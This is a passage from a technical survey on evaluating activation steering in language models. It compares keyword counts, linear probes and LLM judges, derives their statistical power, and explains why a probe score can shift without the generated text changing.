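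Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) used both measures in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selects 8 of 128. They steered with experts rather than an SAE feature. At each layer, they found the expert that the router most often selected for a concept's words, and they raised the router's score for that expert in layers 16 to 31. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen expert at each layer.

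To avoid a result that merely echoed the words used to find the experts, they also found the experts with Chinese words, measured English ones, and held out a second English list that played no part in the search. On 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", steering towards religion raised the probability of religion words to 7.1 times its level under random steering, and to 12.4 times on the held-out list. Steering towards money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but had no effect on the held-out money list.

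In a wider test of nine concepts, religion and money steered strongly. Law steered weakly and had no effect on its held-out list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer reliably.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the held-out money words were already common in neutral text and had little room to rise. This is not very convincing, since common words can still become several times more likely, and the study found no relation between word frequency and how well a concept steered. They do not explain the result for law, but their specificity check, in which they steered towards each concept and measured the words of all the others, points to one possible explanation. Steering towards law raised the log-odds of law words by 0.55 and those of religion words by 0.70. The experts chosen for law may therefore promote something broader that a few words on the first list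 happened to share. Steering towards religion, by contrast, raised the log-odds of religion words by 2.59, more than those of any other concept's words. Without the second list and the other concepts' lists, the small rise in law words would have looked like a modest success.

The rise in probability barely affected the text. Money words made up about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than under random steering. Steering changed format much more. When Athmaram and colleagues steered a colon in Python code towards the experts used for colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters written. Steering only the first four tokens raised this to 60%. They conclude that digits reinforce themselves, since each digit makes another more likely, and hypothesise that concept words do not.

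A simpler part of the explanation may be that the effect is small. The probability of religion words rose from 0.12% to 0.83% per token. At the higher rate, a model would write about one religion token in 120, so a short text would usually contain none. In OLMoE, a smaller model, steering raised the average probability of religion words from 0.32% to 0.41%, yet the number of texts containing one fell from 5 in 60 to 1 in 60. With so few hits, chance could explain the fall. The summed probability is better for detecting a small shift towards a subject, but a keyword count is necessary to support a claim about what the model writes.

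### The advantages of counting

A keyword count uses only the finished text, so it changes only if the words change, and the same list works for any model that writes in the same language.

Keyword counts take little compute, and readers can check them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen published their generated texts with a script that recalculates every number in the paper without running a model. A reader who thinks "nature" should have stayed on the list can put it back and count again. Few readers could check a probe this way, and even with the weights they could not see which words produced a high score.

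Sometimes the words a model produces are informative enough without a keyword list. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) assigned 7,278 SAE features of Gemma-2-9B to 46 topics in finance and economics. To test the assignments, they steered the model towards each topic in turn while asking it to name three finance or economic concepts without explaining them. Steering towards derivatives produced words such as "option", "call" and "straddle", while steering towards governance produced "board", "succession" and "activist".

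This shows clearly, without statistics, that the topics have different effects. But the test is easy because the prompt already asks for financial terms, so the steering only had to change which ones the model chose. The result does not establish that steering would introduce finance into a text about something else. A fixed keyword list is also unreliable for words like "option", "call" and "board", which fit their topics here but in general text would mostly have nothing to do with finance.

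### Comparing counts with a judge

Researchers measure how often a keyword count is wrong by having a judge read the same texts. Precision is the share of keyword matches that the judge confirms, and recall is the share of the judge's positive cases that the keywords match. Two recent comparisons concern refusals, for which the keywords are phrases such as "I cannot".

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest steering strength at which an SAE feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They checked their phrase list for detecting refusals against an independent judge on 160 texts, half of them refusals. The list found 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one of the 80 other texts, giving a precision of 97.9% and a recall of 57.5%. It agreed with the judge on 78.1% of the texts overall, but on only 60% at steering strength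 10 and 50% at strength 20. In a sample split evenly between refusals and other texts, a scorer that never reported a refusal would also reach 50%.

Khan and colleagues attribute the fall to broken, repetitive output that contains no refusal phrases. This may be right, but the correct label for such text is also unclear, so some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge.

The other comparison is much larger. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards refusing harmless requests. A third model, Gemma-2-27B, classified 28,400 of the responses. A regular expression, a search pattern that can cover several wordings at once, was used to search the same responses for apologies and phrases such as "I must decline". The two methods agreed on 85.2% of responses, but Gemma classified 46.3% as refusals and the regular expression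 matched only 34.4%. If Gemma's classifications were all correct, the regular expression had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%.

The judge's instructions also counted deflecting and moralising as refusal, so part of the gap reflects a broader definition and not a failure to find the right phrases. Simple agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

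κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each method reports a refusal. Here p_e is 51% and κ is 0.70. On responses to harmful requests, Bodin and colleagues compared the same judge with a separate classifier. Agreement was 94.9%, but κ was only 0.74, because both methods marked about nine responses in ten as negative.

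In both comparisons the phrase lists were precise and incomplete. The effect on a steering result follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the true share of refusals, r the recall, and q the share of other texts that the list wrongly flags. The measured share is r·p + q·(1 − p), so if steering changes the true share by Δp, the measured change is

(r − q)·Δp

For Khan and colleagues, r is 0.575 and q is 1/80, or 0.0125, so a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a true rise of about 18 points. The correction is valid only if r and q are the same with and without steering, but agreement falls at high steering strengths, which suggests they are not.

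Khan and colleagues' main result is a correlation between a feature's direction, relative to the others in the SAE, and the strength needed to steer with it. They argue that the keyword count's misses make this result conservative. Random misses would weaken the correlation. But a feature that makes the model decline in softer language would wrongly appear hard to steer with, and if such features have something in common, the error could raise or lower the correlation.

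Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. Precision would fall from 97.9% to about 71% if r and q stayed the same but only 5% of texts contained refusals. The exact figure is uncertain because q is estimated from a single wrong hit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, searched for meaningless codes in brackets, which some of their steered texts contained in place of content. In 72 texts steered with three features at once, all seven hits were genuine. In 2,400 texts steered in random directions, there were six hits, of which three were ordinary brackets such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were repeated phrases, and one was possibly genuine.

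We can't infer the error rate of a medical word list from either comparison with a judge. A medical text has many chances to match the list, so the list's recall may be higher than a refusal list's, but ambiguous words probably increase q. A researcher can measure both r and q by having a judge label about 200 texts without knowing which ones are steered, and should calculate them separately for the steered and unsteered texts.

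### Misses and false hits

Most misses come from paraphrase. Khan and colleagues cite a response that declines a request by objecting that it "perpetuates a harmful stereotype". In a subject domain such as medicine, the sentence "She shone a light into his eyes and asked how many fingers she was holding up" describes an examination without using any word from a typical keyword list.

Steering can also replace one vocabulary with another. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen increased the "AI self-disclaimer" feature to c = +500, the share of texts containing one of their eight philosophical nouns fell from 88.5% to 61.5%, so by that measure the text became less philosophical. But hits from a different list, of words for introspection, rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The model was writing sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought", which contains none of the eight nouns but contains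 "nature", one of the two they had dropped.

False hits can come from the prompt. At c = −1,000, 8 of 96 answers to questions about the model's identity contained one of the eight nouns, and most only repeated a word from a question such as "Can you feel emotions?". The medicine example avoids this by using prompts that don't mention health. If that isn't possible, the researcher can exclude the prompt's words from the count.

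Whether negation makes a keyword count wrong depends on what the count is meant to measure. "He had no fever and didn't need a doctor" is still about health, so counting "fever" and "doctor" is reasonable for identifying the topic, but not for deciding whether someone was ill. A Qwen answer that begins "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" produces a hit for "emotion" even though the sentence is a denial. Phrase lists have the same problem. A list for detecting refusals that includes "I cannot" would also match "I cannot recommend this book highly enough", which is praise.

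Repetition is the most serious problem under strong steering because it can raise or lower a count. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features together, philosophical nouns appeared in 32 of 36 recipes and sets of instructions. But those texts had only 35% of the normal variety of words, and every one repeated phrases or drew on a very small vocabulary. The standard check for broken text, which looks for very short outputs and immediate repetition of a word or character, flagged none of them. In the screen of 50 features, by contrast, the share of texts containing one feature's listed words fell from 45.8% to at most 2.1%. Inspection showed that the model was writing strings of words separated by commas, so the drop was not evidence of a change of subject.

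A useful safeguard is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. If the ratio falls well below its unsteered value on the same prompts, the keyword count comes from damaged text. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, so the comparison should use texts of similar length.

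## Why a real change in the text can move the probe more than the word count

In the illustrative medicine example, steering raised the average probe score by one standard deviation but raised the number of listed words only from 1.0 to 1.2 per text. Both were measured on the finished texts rather than inside the model, so the writing did change, and the probe was more sensitive to that change than the word count was. A short calculation of how steering alters word probabilities explains most of the difference.

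### Steering as a tilt of word probabilities

Let p(x) be the probability that the unsteered model writes token x at a given position. Suppose steering changes it to

q(x) = p(x)·exp(ε·u(x)) / Z

where u(x) is how strongly the feature favours x, ε is the strength of the steering, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. If ε is 0.1 and "surgeon" lies 4 units above "carpenter" in u, steering makes "surgeon" about 1.5 times as likely relative to "carpenter" as it was before.

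This form suits language models because they exponentiate their logits to get probabilities, so adding ε·u(x) to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(ε·u(x)), before rescaling. When the steering happens in a middle layer, the later layers transform the added direction before it reaches the logits. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) analyses this with the Jacobian, a matrix of how sensitive each logit is to each activation. For weak steering, u is roughly the Jacobian multiplied by the steering direction, with an error that grows with the square of the steering strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also derives that, if concepts correspond to directions, the log-odds of a concept change in proportion to the steering strength. This supports treating ε as proportional to c.

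*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified model in which the tilt is exact. The steering vector is the average representation of contexts about a concept minus the average for other contexts, and u(x) is the average log-probability of x after contexts about the concept minus its average after the others. A classifier that adds up the log-odds of each word in a text would use weights close to u(x). This is a good reason to expect a medical probe to correlate with the tilt when the steering vector comes from a similar contrast between texts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an SAE feature, because its direction comes from a different kind of training.

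Now let g(x) be any number assigned to a token. For a keyword count, g is 1 for listed words and 0 for the rest. For a probe, it is the token's probe score. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which concerns steering generative models towards a reward, gives an exact identity for the change in the average of such a number:

E_q[g] − E_p[g] = Cov(g, exp(ε·u)/Z)

The covariance is taken over unsteered text. For small ε, this becomes

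E_q[g] − E_p[g] ≈ ε·Cov(g, u)

If g is u, the covariance is the variance of u. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this special case to show that the average of the tilted quantity never falls as the steering gets stronger.

Over a text of T tokens, the total of g changes by T·ε·Cov(g, u). If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation of that total is √T·SD(g). Dividing the first by the second gives the change in standard deviations:

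standardised shift = √T·ε·SD(u)·Corr(g, u)

Text length and the strength of the tilt are the same for the probe and the word count, so the two differ only in how strongly they correlate with the actual tilt. The one with the higher correlation is the better instrument.

For a word list, the correlation has a simple form. If listed words make up a share π of all tokens and lie on average k standard deviations above the mean in u, then

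Corr = k·√(π/(1 − π))

The square root lowers the correlation for a short list. For a list that covers 0.5% of tokens, the square root is 0.07, so the listed words would have to average 7 standard deviations above the mean to give a correlation of 0.5.

The variance of u also determines how much steering damages the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model, weak steering of strength ε raises the cross-entropy on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by about ½·ε²·Var(u) per token. The damage grows with the square of the strength, while a count or a probe score changes in proportion to the strength itself, so moderate steering can change the subject of a text and leave the prose fluent.

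### How many texts each measure needs

In an example with round numbers, separate from the medicine one, each text has 100 tokens, ε is 0.1 and SD(u) is 1. Listed words make up 0.5% of tokens and have u values 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the list's correlation with u is 0.28. Hits per text rise from 0.5 to 0.7, a shift of 0.28 standard deviations. (The exact formula gives about 0.74 hits, because the exponential curves upwards.) A probe whose correlation with u is 0.5 shifts by 0.5 standard deviations.

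With 100 unsteered and 100 steered texts, and hits that follow a Poisson distribution (the pattern of independent rare events), the difference in counts divided by its standard error is

z = 0.2 / √((0.5 + 0.7)/100) ≈ 1.8

The probe's test statistic is 0.5/√(2/100), or about 3.5. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so in this experiment the probe would show a clear effect, while the count's effect would fall just short of significance.

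Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a true effect of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires

n ≈ 7.85·(variance without steering + variance with steering) / difference²

texts in each group. The probe needs about 63 and the count about 235.

Real counts usually vary more than Poisson counts, because hits cluster. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, but if hits always came in groups of three, the variance would be three times the mean. This extra variance is called overdispersion, and it raises the required number of texts in proportion.

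| Measure | Shift in standard deviations | z with 100 texts per group | Texts per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count, variance equal to the mean | 0.28 | 1.8 | 235 |
| Word count, variance twice the mean | 0.20 | 1.3 | 471 |
| Word count, variance three times the mean | 0.16 | 1.1 | 706 |
| Probe, correlation of 0.5 with the tilt | 0.50 | 3.5 | 63 |

Probe scores also cluster, because the sentences of a text share a subject. The average score therefore varies more between texts than the √T rule implies, so the same shift amounts to fewer standard deviations. Overdispersion widens the probe's advantage only if keyword hits cluster more strongly than probe scores do. A researcher can check this by measuring the variance of the keyword count and of the average probe score on unsteered texts.

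Errors in the word list further increase the number of texts needed. If the list misses half of the relevant words at random, the experiment needs twice as many texts. False hits that steering does not affect have a similar effect. Adding an average of 0.5 false hits per text turns an increase in the average count from 0.5 to 0.7 into one from 1.0 to 1.2, which raises the number of texts needed from 235 to about 430. *In Search of Meaning* (2019), a paper on the computational analysis of financial documents, warns against assuming that a very large sample solves this problem. It cites an error rate of 32% for a word list used to identify causal sentences, and argues that careful hand coding of a few hundred documents can have more power than automated coding of tens of thousands.

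The word count also changes from 1.0 to 1.2 in the medicine example. There, z is about 1.35 for the count and 7.1 for the probe, and 80% power would need about 430 texts per group for the count but only 16 for the probe. The count shifted by 0.2 standard deviations and the probe by 1.0, so if the tilt explains the whole difference, the probe's correlation with it is five times the list's. The list's correlation may be lower because words like "operation" and "ward" produce false hits, or because the feature promotes medical writing in general and favours the listed words only slightly. If the probe's correlation is 0.5, the list's is 0.1, and the listed words lie only one standard deviation up in u.

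### Change in words outside the list

In the worked example, the listed words account for 8% of the variance of u (0.5% of tokens times 4²). The other 92% comes from words outside the list, so most of the change in the text involves uncounted words. A longer list can help, but only if the new words respond to the steering. If the added words are together as common as the original ones, the correlation improves when they lie at least 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of u and gets worse when they lie lower.

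Common words can matter more than rare technical ones. A word that makes up 2% of all tokens and is one standard deviation above the mean in u has a correlation of 0.14 with the tilt. A word that makes up 0.02% of tokens and is four standard deviations above the mean has a correlation of 0.06. A feature that leads the model to describe people's bodies and how long their discomfort lasts could make "she", "felt" and "until" more common, even though none of them is a medical word.

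Keyword counts often miss changes of register or framing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Gemma feature whose label concerned AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At c = −200, the model replaced its disclaimer with a collective voice that spoke as "we", and the text passed every coherence check. A count of disclaimer phrases would show that the disclaimer was gone but not what replaced it, because hardly any subject list would include "we". A probe would do better only if its training texts differed in their use of a collective voice.

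The same concept can also appear under other names. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary of features for several language models, compares the tokens that activate a feature in each model. It treats the overlap between these tokens as a lower bound on shared meaning, because one concept often appears in different languages and word fragments.

A comparison without steering gives direct evidence that a trained probe can pick up information outside a word list. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) classified 10,103 texts by sentiment, using either a lexicon of sentiment words or a probe on SAE features. The AUROC was 0.676 for the lexicon and 0.838 for the probe. By the conversion given earlier for bell-shaped scores, the lexicon separated the two classes by 0.65 standard deviations and the probe by 1.4. If steering moved texts part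 of the way from one class to the other along this natural difference, the lexicon would need between four and five times as many texts as the probe to detect the move. But steering may not follow the natural difference, and a lexicon tailored to these texts might have done better.

### Floors, ceilings and sampling

A count also needs room to move. If hits are independent, a text contains μ of them on average and steering raises that average by a fraction δ, the number of texts needed in each group is

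n ≈ 7.85·(2 + δ) / (μ·δ²)

The number of texts needed is inversely proportional to μ. Of the practical texts that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected from Qwen, 0.3% contained a listed noun. Even if steering doubled that rate, an experiment would need nearly 8,000 texts in each group to detect the increase reliably.

The share of texts with at least one keyword hit has little room to rise when it is already near 100%. In Gemma's introspective texts it was 97.7%, which corresponds to about 3.8 hits per text if hits are independent. With 20% more hits, the share would be only 98.9%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,750 texts per group, compared with about 115 if every hit is counted.

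A linear probe score has no minimum or maximum, which is another advantage over the count. Researchers lose this advantage when they convert the score into a probability. A text whose score rises from −6 to −5 has moved as far as one whose score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, but its medical probability rises only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

The sampling method can also set a minimum probability below which a word never appears. Many researchers, including Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, use nucleus sampling, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. A listed word with a probability of 0.1% usually falls outside that group, and steering can double its probability without bringing it in. Steering may also change the choice between "office" and "clinic", which are both in the group. If "clinic" is not on the list, only the probe detects that change.

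Sampling can hide a shift even without such a cut-off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become more likely but remain too rare for a measure based on sampled text to detect, as happened in the experiments by Athmaram and colleagues. A probe that reads the text can also miss the shift, because its score will be the same if sampling produces the same text with and without steering.

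Taimeskhanov and colleagues define a concept as a set of tokens, so in their model a complete list of those tokens would capture the whole concept. They acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to such a set. Their theory therefore explains the effect of sampling, but it leaves out changes that spread across unlisted words.

### Dependent tokens and probes that read context

The √T formula assumes that tokens are independent and that each has a fixed probe score, but neither is true of real text. Once the model has written "clinic", it is more likely to write "nurse" and "appointment" later, even without further steering. The probe's score for a token also depends on what came before, so "he was cold" can score differently after a sentence about fever than after one about snow.

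A more general version of the formula holds for real text. At each position, take u for the token that the model wrote and subtract the average of u over all the tokens it could have written there. Let s be the sum of these differences over the text. For any measurement G of a whole text, whether a count or the average score of a probe that reads context, the change in its mean under weak steering is

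ε·Cov(G, s)

The terms of s are uncorrelated, so its standard deviation is about √T·SD(u), where SD(u) is now the typical spread of u among the possible next tokens. The standardised shift is again √T·ε·SD(u), but multiplied by Corr(G, s). This correlation includes all the effects of an early "clinic" on the later text, so it can no longer be calculated from word frequencies alone. Either the probe or the word count may have the higher correlation.

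A researcher can estimate whether the probe or the keyword count is more sensitive to a feature before generating any steered text. For each unsteered text, the researcher computes its log-probability under the steered model and subtracts its log-probability under the unsteered one. For weak steering, this difference is close to ε·s plus a nearly constant term. The researcher then correlates the difference with the keyword count and with the probe score. The instrument with the higher correlation is the more sensitive one for that feature.

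*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses a closely related measure. It builds topics from SAE features, steers a model towards each topic, and tests whether this raises the likelihood of existing documents about the topic more than that of other documents. Because the documents already exist, the result doesn't depend on whether the model samples a particular word.

### Studies that used both kinds of measure

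Very few published experiments seem to score the same steered texts with both a domain probe and a list of subject words, so the explanation above rests mainly on the derivation. The closest experiments use other classifiers, human raters or language-model judges instead of the probe.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models while the models summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. They measured sentiment with VADER, a lexicon that gives each word a positive or negative rating, and with a trained transformer classifier. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods gave similar average scores, and both scores rose steadily with steering strength.

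This evidence suggests that there isn't always a gap between a trained classifier and a lexicon. VADER has thousands of rated words, many of them common, so its correlation with a sentiment tilt could be much higher than that of a short list of medical nouns. But the comparison doesn't show which measure would need fewer texts, because two measures can have the same average and very different variances.

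Braun and colleagues measured topic with scores based on latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that describes each topic by the probabilities of its words. These scores are similar to a weighted keyword count. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarising news, topic steering at strength 1 raised the average topic score only from 0.14 to 0.16, while sentiment steering at the same strength raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.20. At strength 2, the topic score reached 0.25 and the sentiment score 0.79. Telling the model in the prompt to focus on the topic also gave a topic score of only 0.16. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the topic measure is insensitive to a modest change of focus or the summaries had little freedom to change their subject.

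A trained classifier's score can also stay at zero under weak steering. In the same small model, the average toxicity score was 0.00 without steering and at strength 1, and 0.10 at strength 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this delayed rise to safety training.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated how positive emotion-steered texts were. The researchers also calculated the share of words that were on a profanity list, because steering towards anger pushed the model towards profanity. Under two prompt conditions, texts steered in the positive direction received average ratings of 7.88 and 6.70, and those steered in the negative direction received 1.07 and 1.08. The negative ratings hardly varied, which suggests that they had reached the bottom of the scale. A profanity count could still distinguish degrees of anger among texts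 with ratings this low.

### When the word count moves more

The tilt formula also predicts when a count will change more than a probe score. Suppose a feature promotes only the word "dose", which accounts for a tenth of the hits on a list covering 0.5% of tokens. The count for the whole list then has a correlation of 0.32 with the tilt. If the probe's score for "dose" is three standard deviations above its average token score, the probe's correlation is 0.07. Counting "dose" alone would give a correlation of 1. The feature that responded to "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffins" is close to this case.

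Researchers can also build such a direction on purpose. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) constructs steering vectors that replace one word with another. A vector trained to replace "treasury" with "bank" did so reliably, but it worked poorly on prompts where the model would otherwise have written a different word, such as "lender". On prompts where the model would have written "treasury", the count of "bank" would rise sharply, but a probe for finance would probably change little because both words belong to that domain.

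Strong steering shifts the count more than the probe, even when the feature affects many words, because the exponential raises the probabilities of the most favoured words disproportionately. In the worked example, the two shift by about the same number of unsteered standard deviations when ε reaches roughly 0.3. At ε = 0.5, hits rise from 0.5 to about 3.2 per text, a shift of 3.9 standard deviations. The probe shifts by about 2.8 if its score rises linearly with u. A few texts would be enough to detect either change.

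Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as steering strength increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely, while the few most favoured tokens keep becoming more likely. In a real transformer, the logits eventually depend only on the steering direction, not on the prompt. When they steered models very strongly with a "medical" vector, the most likely next tokens included "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients". The count for a list containing those words would rise enormously, while the count for a list of other medical words could fall. The probe's average, by contrast, cannot exceed the score of the highest-scoring token, however often that token repeats.

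Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, measured this kind of collapse while steering models to explain things by analogy. At moderate strengths, phrases such as "imagine" and "think of it as" rose from 0 to between 1 and 3 per answer, and a language-model judge rated the analogies better. At strength 2, "imagine" alone rose from at most 2 occurrences to between 37 and 40 in Gemma, and the judge's overall score fell from 3.0 to 1.4 out of 5. That score combines analogy quality with fluency and relevance, so much of the fall reflects broken text.

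The cause was a small component of the steering vector, equal to about 10% of its length, that pointed along the output direction for the token "Imagine". Xu removed this component and those for a few related words, which shortened the vector by only 1–5%. At the same strength, the count of "imagine" fell by 92%, to between 3 and 6, and the judge's score recovered. At strength 3 and above, the model sometimes repeated "okay" or "picture" instead, which a keyword list containing only "imagine" would have missed.

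## When the probe score moves but the text does not

The probe score is calculated from activations that include the vector the researcher added, so it can rise even when the model writes the same text it would have written without that vector.

### The direct effect of the added vector

Steering replaces h with h + c·d. A linear probe at the same layer then gives

w·(h + c·d) + b = (w·h + b) + c·(w·d)

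so its score changes by c·(w·d), whatever the prompt is and whatever the model goes on to write. Because d has length one, w·d is the length of w multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and d. Suppose the illustrative medicine feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the medical probe, the probe's weight vector has length 0.2, and c is 20. The score rises by 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2, which takes an activation on the probe's boundary from a medical probability of 50% to one of 77%.

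In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, with the probe. A random vector of the same length would therefore change the score by about 0.09, up or down. The medicine feature clearly changes the score more than that, but this shows only that the feature and the probe point in similar directions. The researcher could have calculated this from the two vectors without running the model.

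At the steered layer, an internal reading equals the probe score for the unmodified model on the same prompt and text, plus the direct effect, c·(w·d). The layers below the intervention never receive the added vector, so they compute the same activations as they would in the unmodified model. In the illustrative medicine example, steering raised the text reading by 1.0. If the neutral prompts don't affect that increase, an internal reading would rise by 2.2. If steering had not changed the text, the internal reading would still rise by 1.2 because of the direct effect.

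Clamping directly changes the probe score by (α − f)·(w·d), and ablation directly changes it by −f·(w·d). Ablating an active feature whose direction is close to the probe's therefore automatically lowers the score.

The direct effect is largest when the steering vector is the probe's own direction, because the cosine is then 1. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, steer in this way. RAPTOR is a logistic probe with a carefully tuned penalty λ, and its weight vector, scaled to length one, becomes the steering vector v. For each prompt and layer, they calculate the strength that takes the probe from its current score g to a target score g*:

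c = (g* − g)/(w·v)

For a target probability of 99.99%, g* is 9.2. The study steered towards and away from the concept in each of four datasets and reached the target every time, which is guaranteed because the formula gives exactly the strength needed. The strengths are more informative than the success rate because they show how widely the amount of interference with the model varied. Their medians ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the hardest case required 249.

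Gao and colleagues note that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good text, so they tested the text separately. They had a language model judge continuations of 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each, without telling it which method had produced them. Among the cases with valid outputs, RAPTOR's vectors produced stronger sentiment than those of a competing method, with similar quality and naturalness. Both methods set their strength by the same rule, so the amount of sentiment in the text can evidently vary even when the probe target is reached.

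### How later layers change the shift

A researcher can also probe a layer above the intervention. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the later probe's score changes by

c·(w_L·d) + Σ w_L·Δ_k

where w_L is the later probe's weight vector and Δ_k is the change that steering causes in the output of layer k. The sum covers the layers between the intervention and the probe. The first term is the added vector itself, which the residual stream carries upwards. The second is the response of the layers in between.

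If the intervening layers respond little to the added vector, the shift in the probe score persists, provided the later probe still points in a similar direction. If they write in the opposite direction, the shift shrinks. For example, if the vector contributes 1.2 to the later score and the layers' response contributes −1.1, only 0.1 remains. The layers can also add to the shift, so that the score rises by more than the vector alone explains.

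A shift may also persist to the last layer and barely affect the text. Transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer uses it. As this vector usually grows longer with depth, the added vector becomes a smaller share of each layer's input, but a probe on the unscaled activations still measures all of it. At the output, a shift that raises every token's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even if the probabilities change, the sampled text may stay the same.

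In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tracked such shifts across the layers of three speech-recognition models, which make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They tested whether moving one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer mistakes would help. They trained probes for the speakers' sex, age and accent at every layer of the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into vectors. They then added a direction at one layer and applied probes to the layers above.

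The target rate is the share of the steered group's recordings that a probe assigns to the other group. In the speech model Whisper, steering along a direction for sex raised this rate at the next layer from 5.52% to 99.87%. At the encoder's last layer, the rate was still 96.53%, compared with 5.13% without steering. Yet the word error rate, which measures mistakes in the transcript, improved by only 0.237 percentage points.

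In another model, Wav2Vec2, the target rate at the next layer rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, the same as in Whisper. By the last layer, the rate was about 40% both with and without steering, a difference of less than one point. The word error rate worsened by 0.118 points. Only the probes at later layers showed that the shift persisted in Whisper but not in Wav2Vec2.

The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of how much the transcripts improved. The largest improvement, 0.684 points, came from steering Spanish speakers' recordings towards English speakers' in the third model, HuBERT. The target rate rose only from 2.78% to 47.22%, although this result comes from only 36 recordings. An accurate probe did not reliably identify a good layer for steering either. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was about zero for sex across Whisper's layers, but 0.64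 for age across HuBERT's.

These results are better evidence about how shifts spread through a model than about whether they change its output. Word error rate does not measure how male or female a transcript is, and it can stay the same when steering corrects some words and introduces errors in others. Bourrel and colleagues report that steering corrected "pad style" to "Padstow" in one recording but ran "Berlin work" together into one word in another. They also chose the 22 settings they report after a wider search, so the improvements are probably somewhat overstated. For a medicine feature, the corresponding test would measure how medical the text is, which is closer to what the probe measures.

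### Features aligned with the probe and features behind the answer

Information can be easy to read from a model's activations without contributing to what the model writes next. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this with a probe for whether a statement is true. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". The paper ranked 16,384 SAE features by their alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by the gradient of the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would give between two and three.

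The study then ablated features and counted how often the answer changed. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating an equally large set of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe's score, however, shifted more when the study ablated the probe-only features (by 0.24, relative to its original size) than when it ablated the shared ones (by 0.05). The larger shift is the direct effect again, since the probe-only features were chosen for a large w·d_i.

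A repeat with five random seeds compared more ways of choosing 16 features:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features in the top row changed both the probe score and the answers the most, so a large change in the score is not a sign that a feature is irrelevant. Unlike the "most aligned" features, they were selected partly by how active they are, which matters because ablating a rarely active feature does little. Removing the entire probe direction also changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's answers, but alignment alone does not show which features are responsible.

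A changed answer also does not establish that a feature represents truth. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only four times. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently supported the answer "True", but removing them did not make the model more honest. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE, and other models or subjects may give different results.

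Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation between the probe score and the next word. They replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse features to reproduce a layer's computation. This let them trace how much each feature contributed to a concept probe's score and, in a second trace of the same prompt, to the logit of the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two traces.

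For toxicity, ablating the features that appeared only in the trace to the probe cut the average probe score from 102.52 to 41.28 and never changed the most likely next token. Ablating the features that appeared only in the trace to the next token changed that token every time, but changed the score by only 0.70. One prompt in the paper suggests why the score and the next token can change independently. It quotes an abusive message in a harassment report and then begins a sentence about what the platform did. A suitable next word is "removed", although the model needs to represent the abuse to understand the report.

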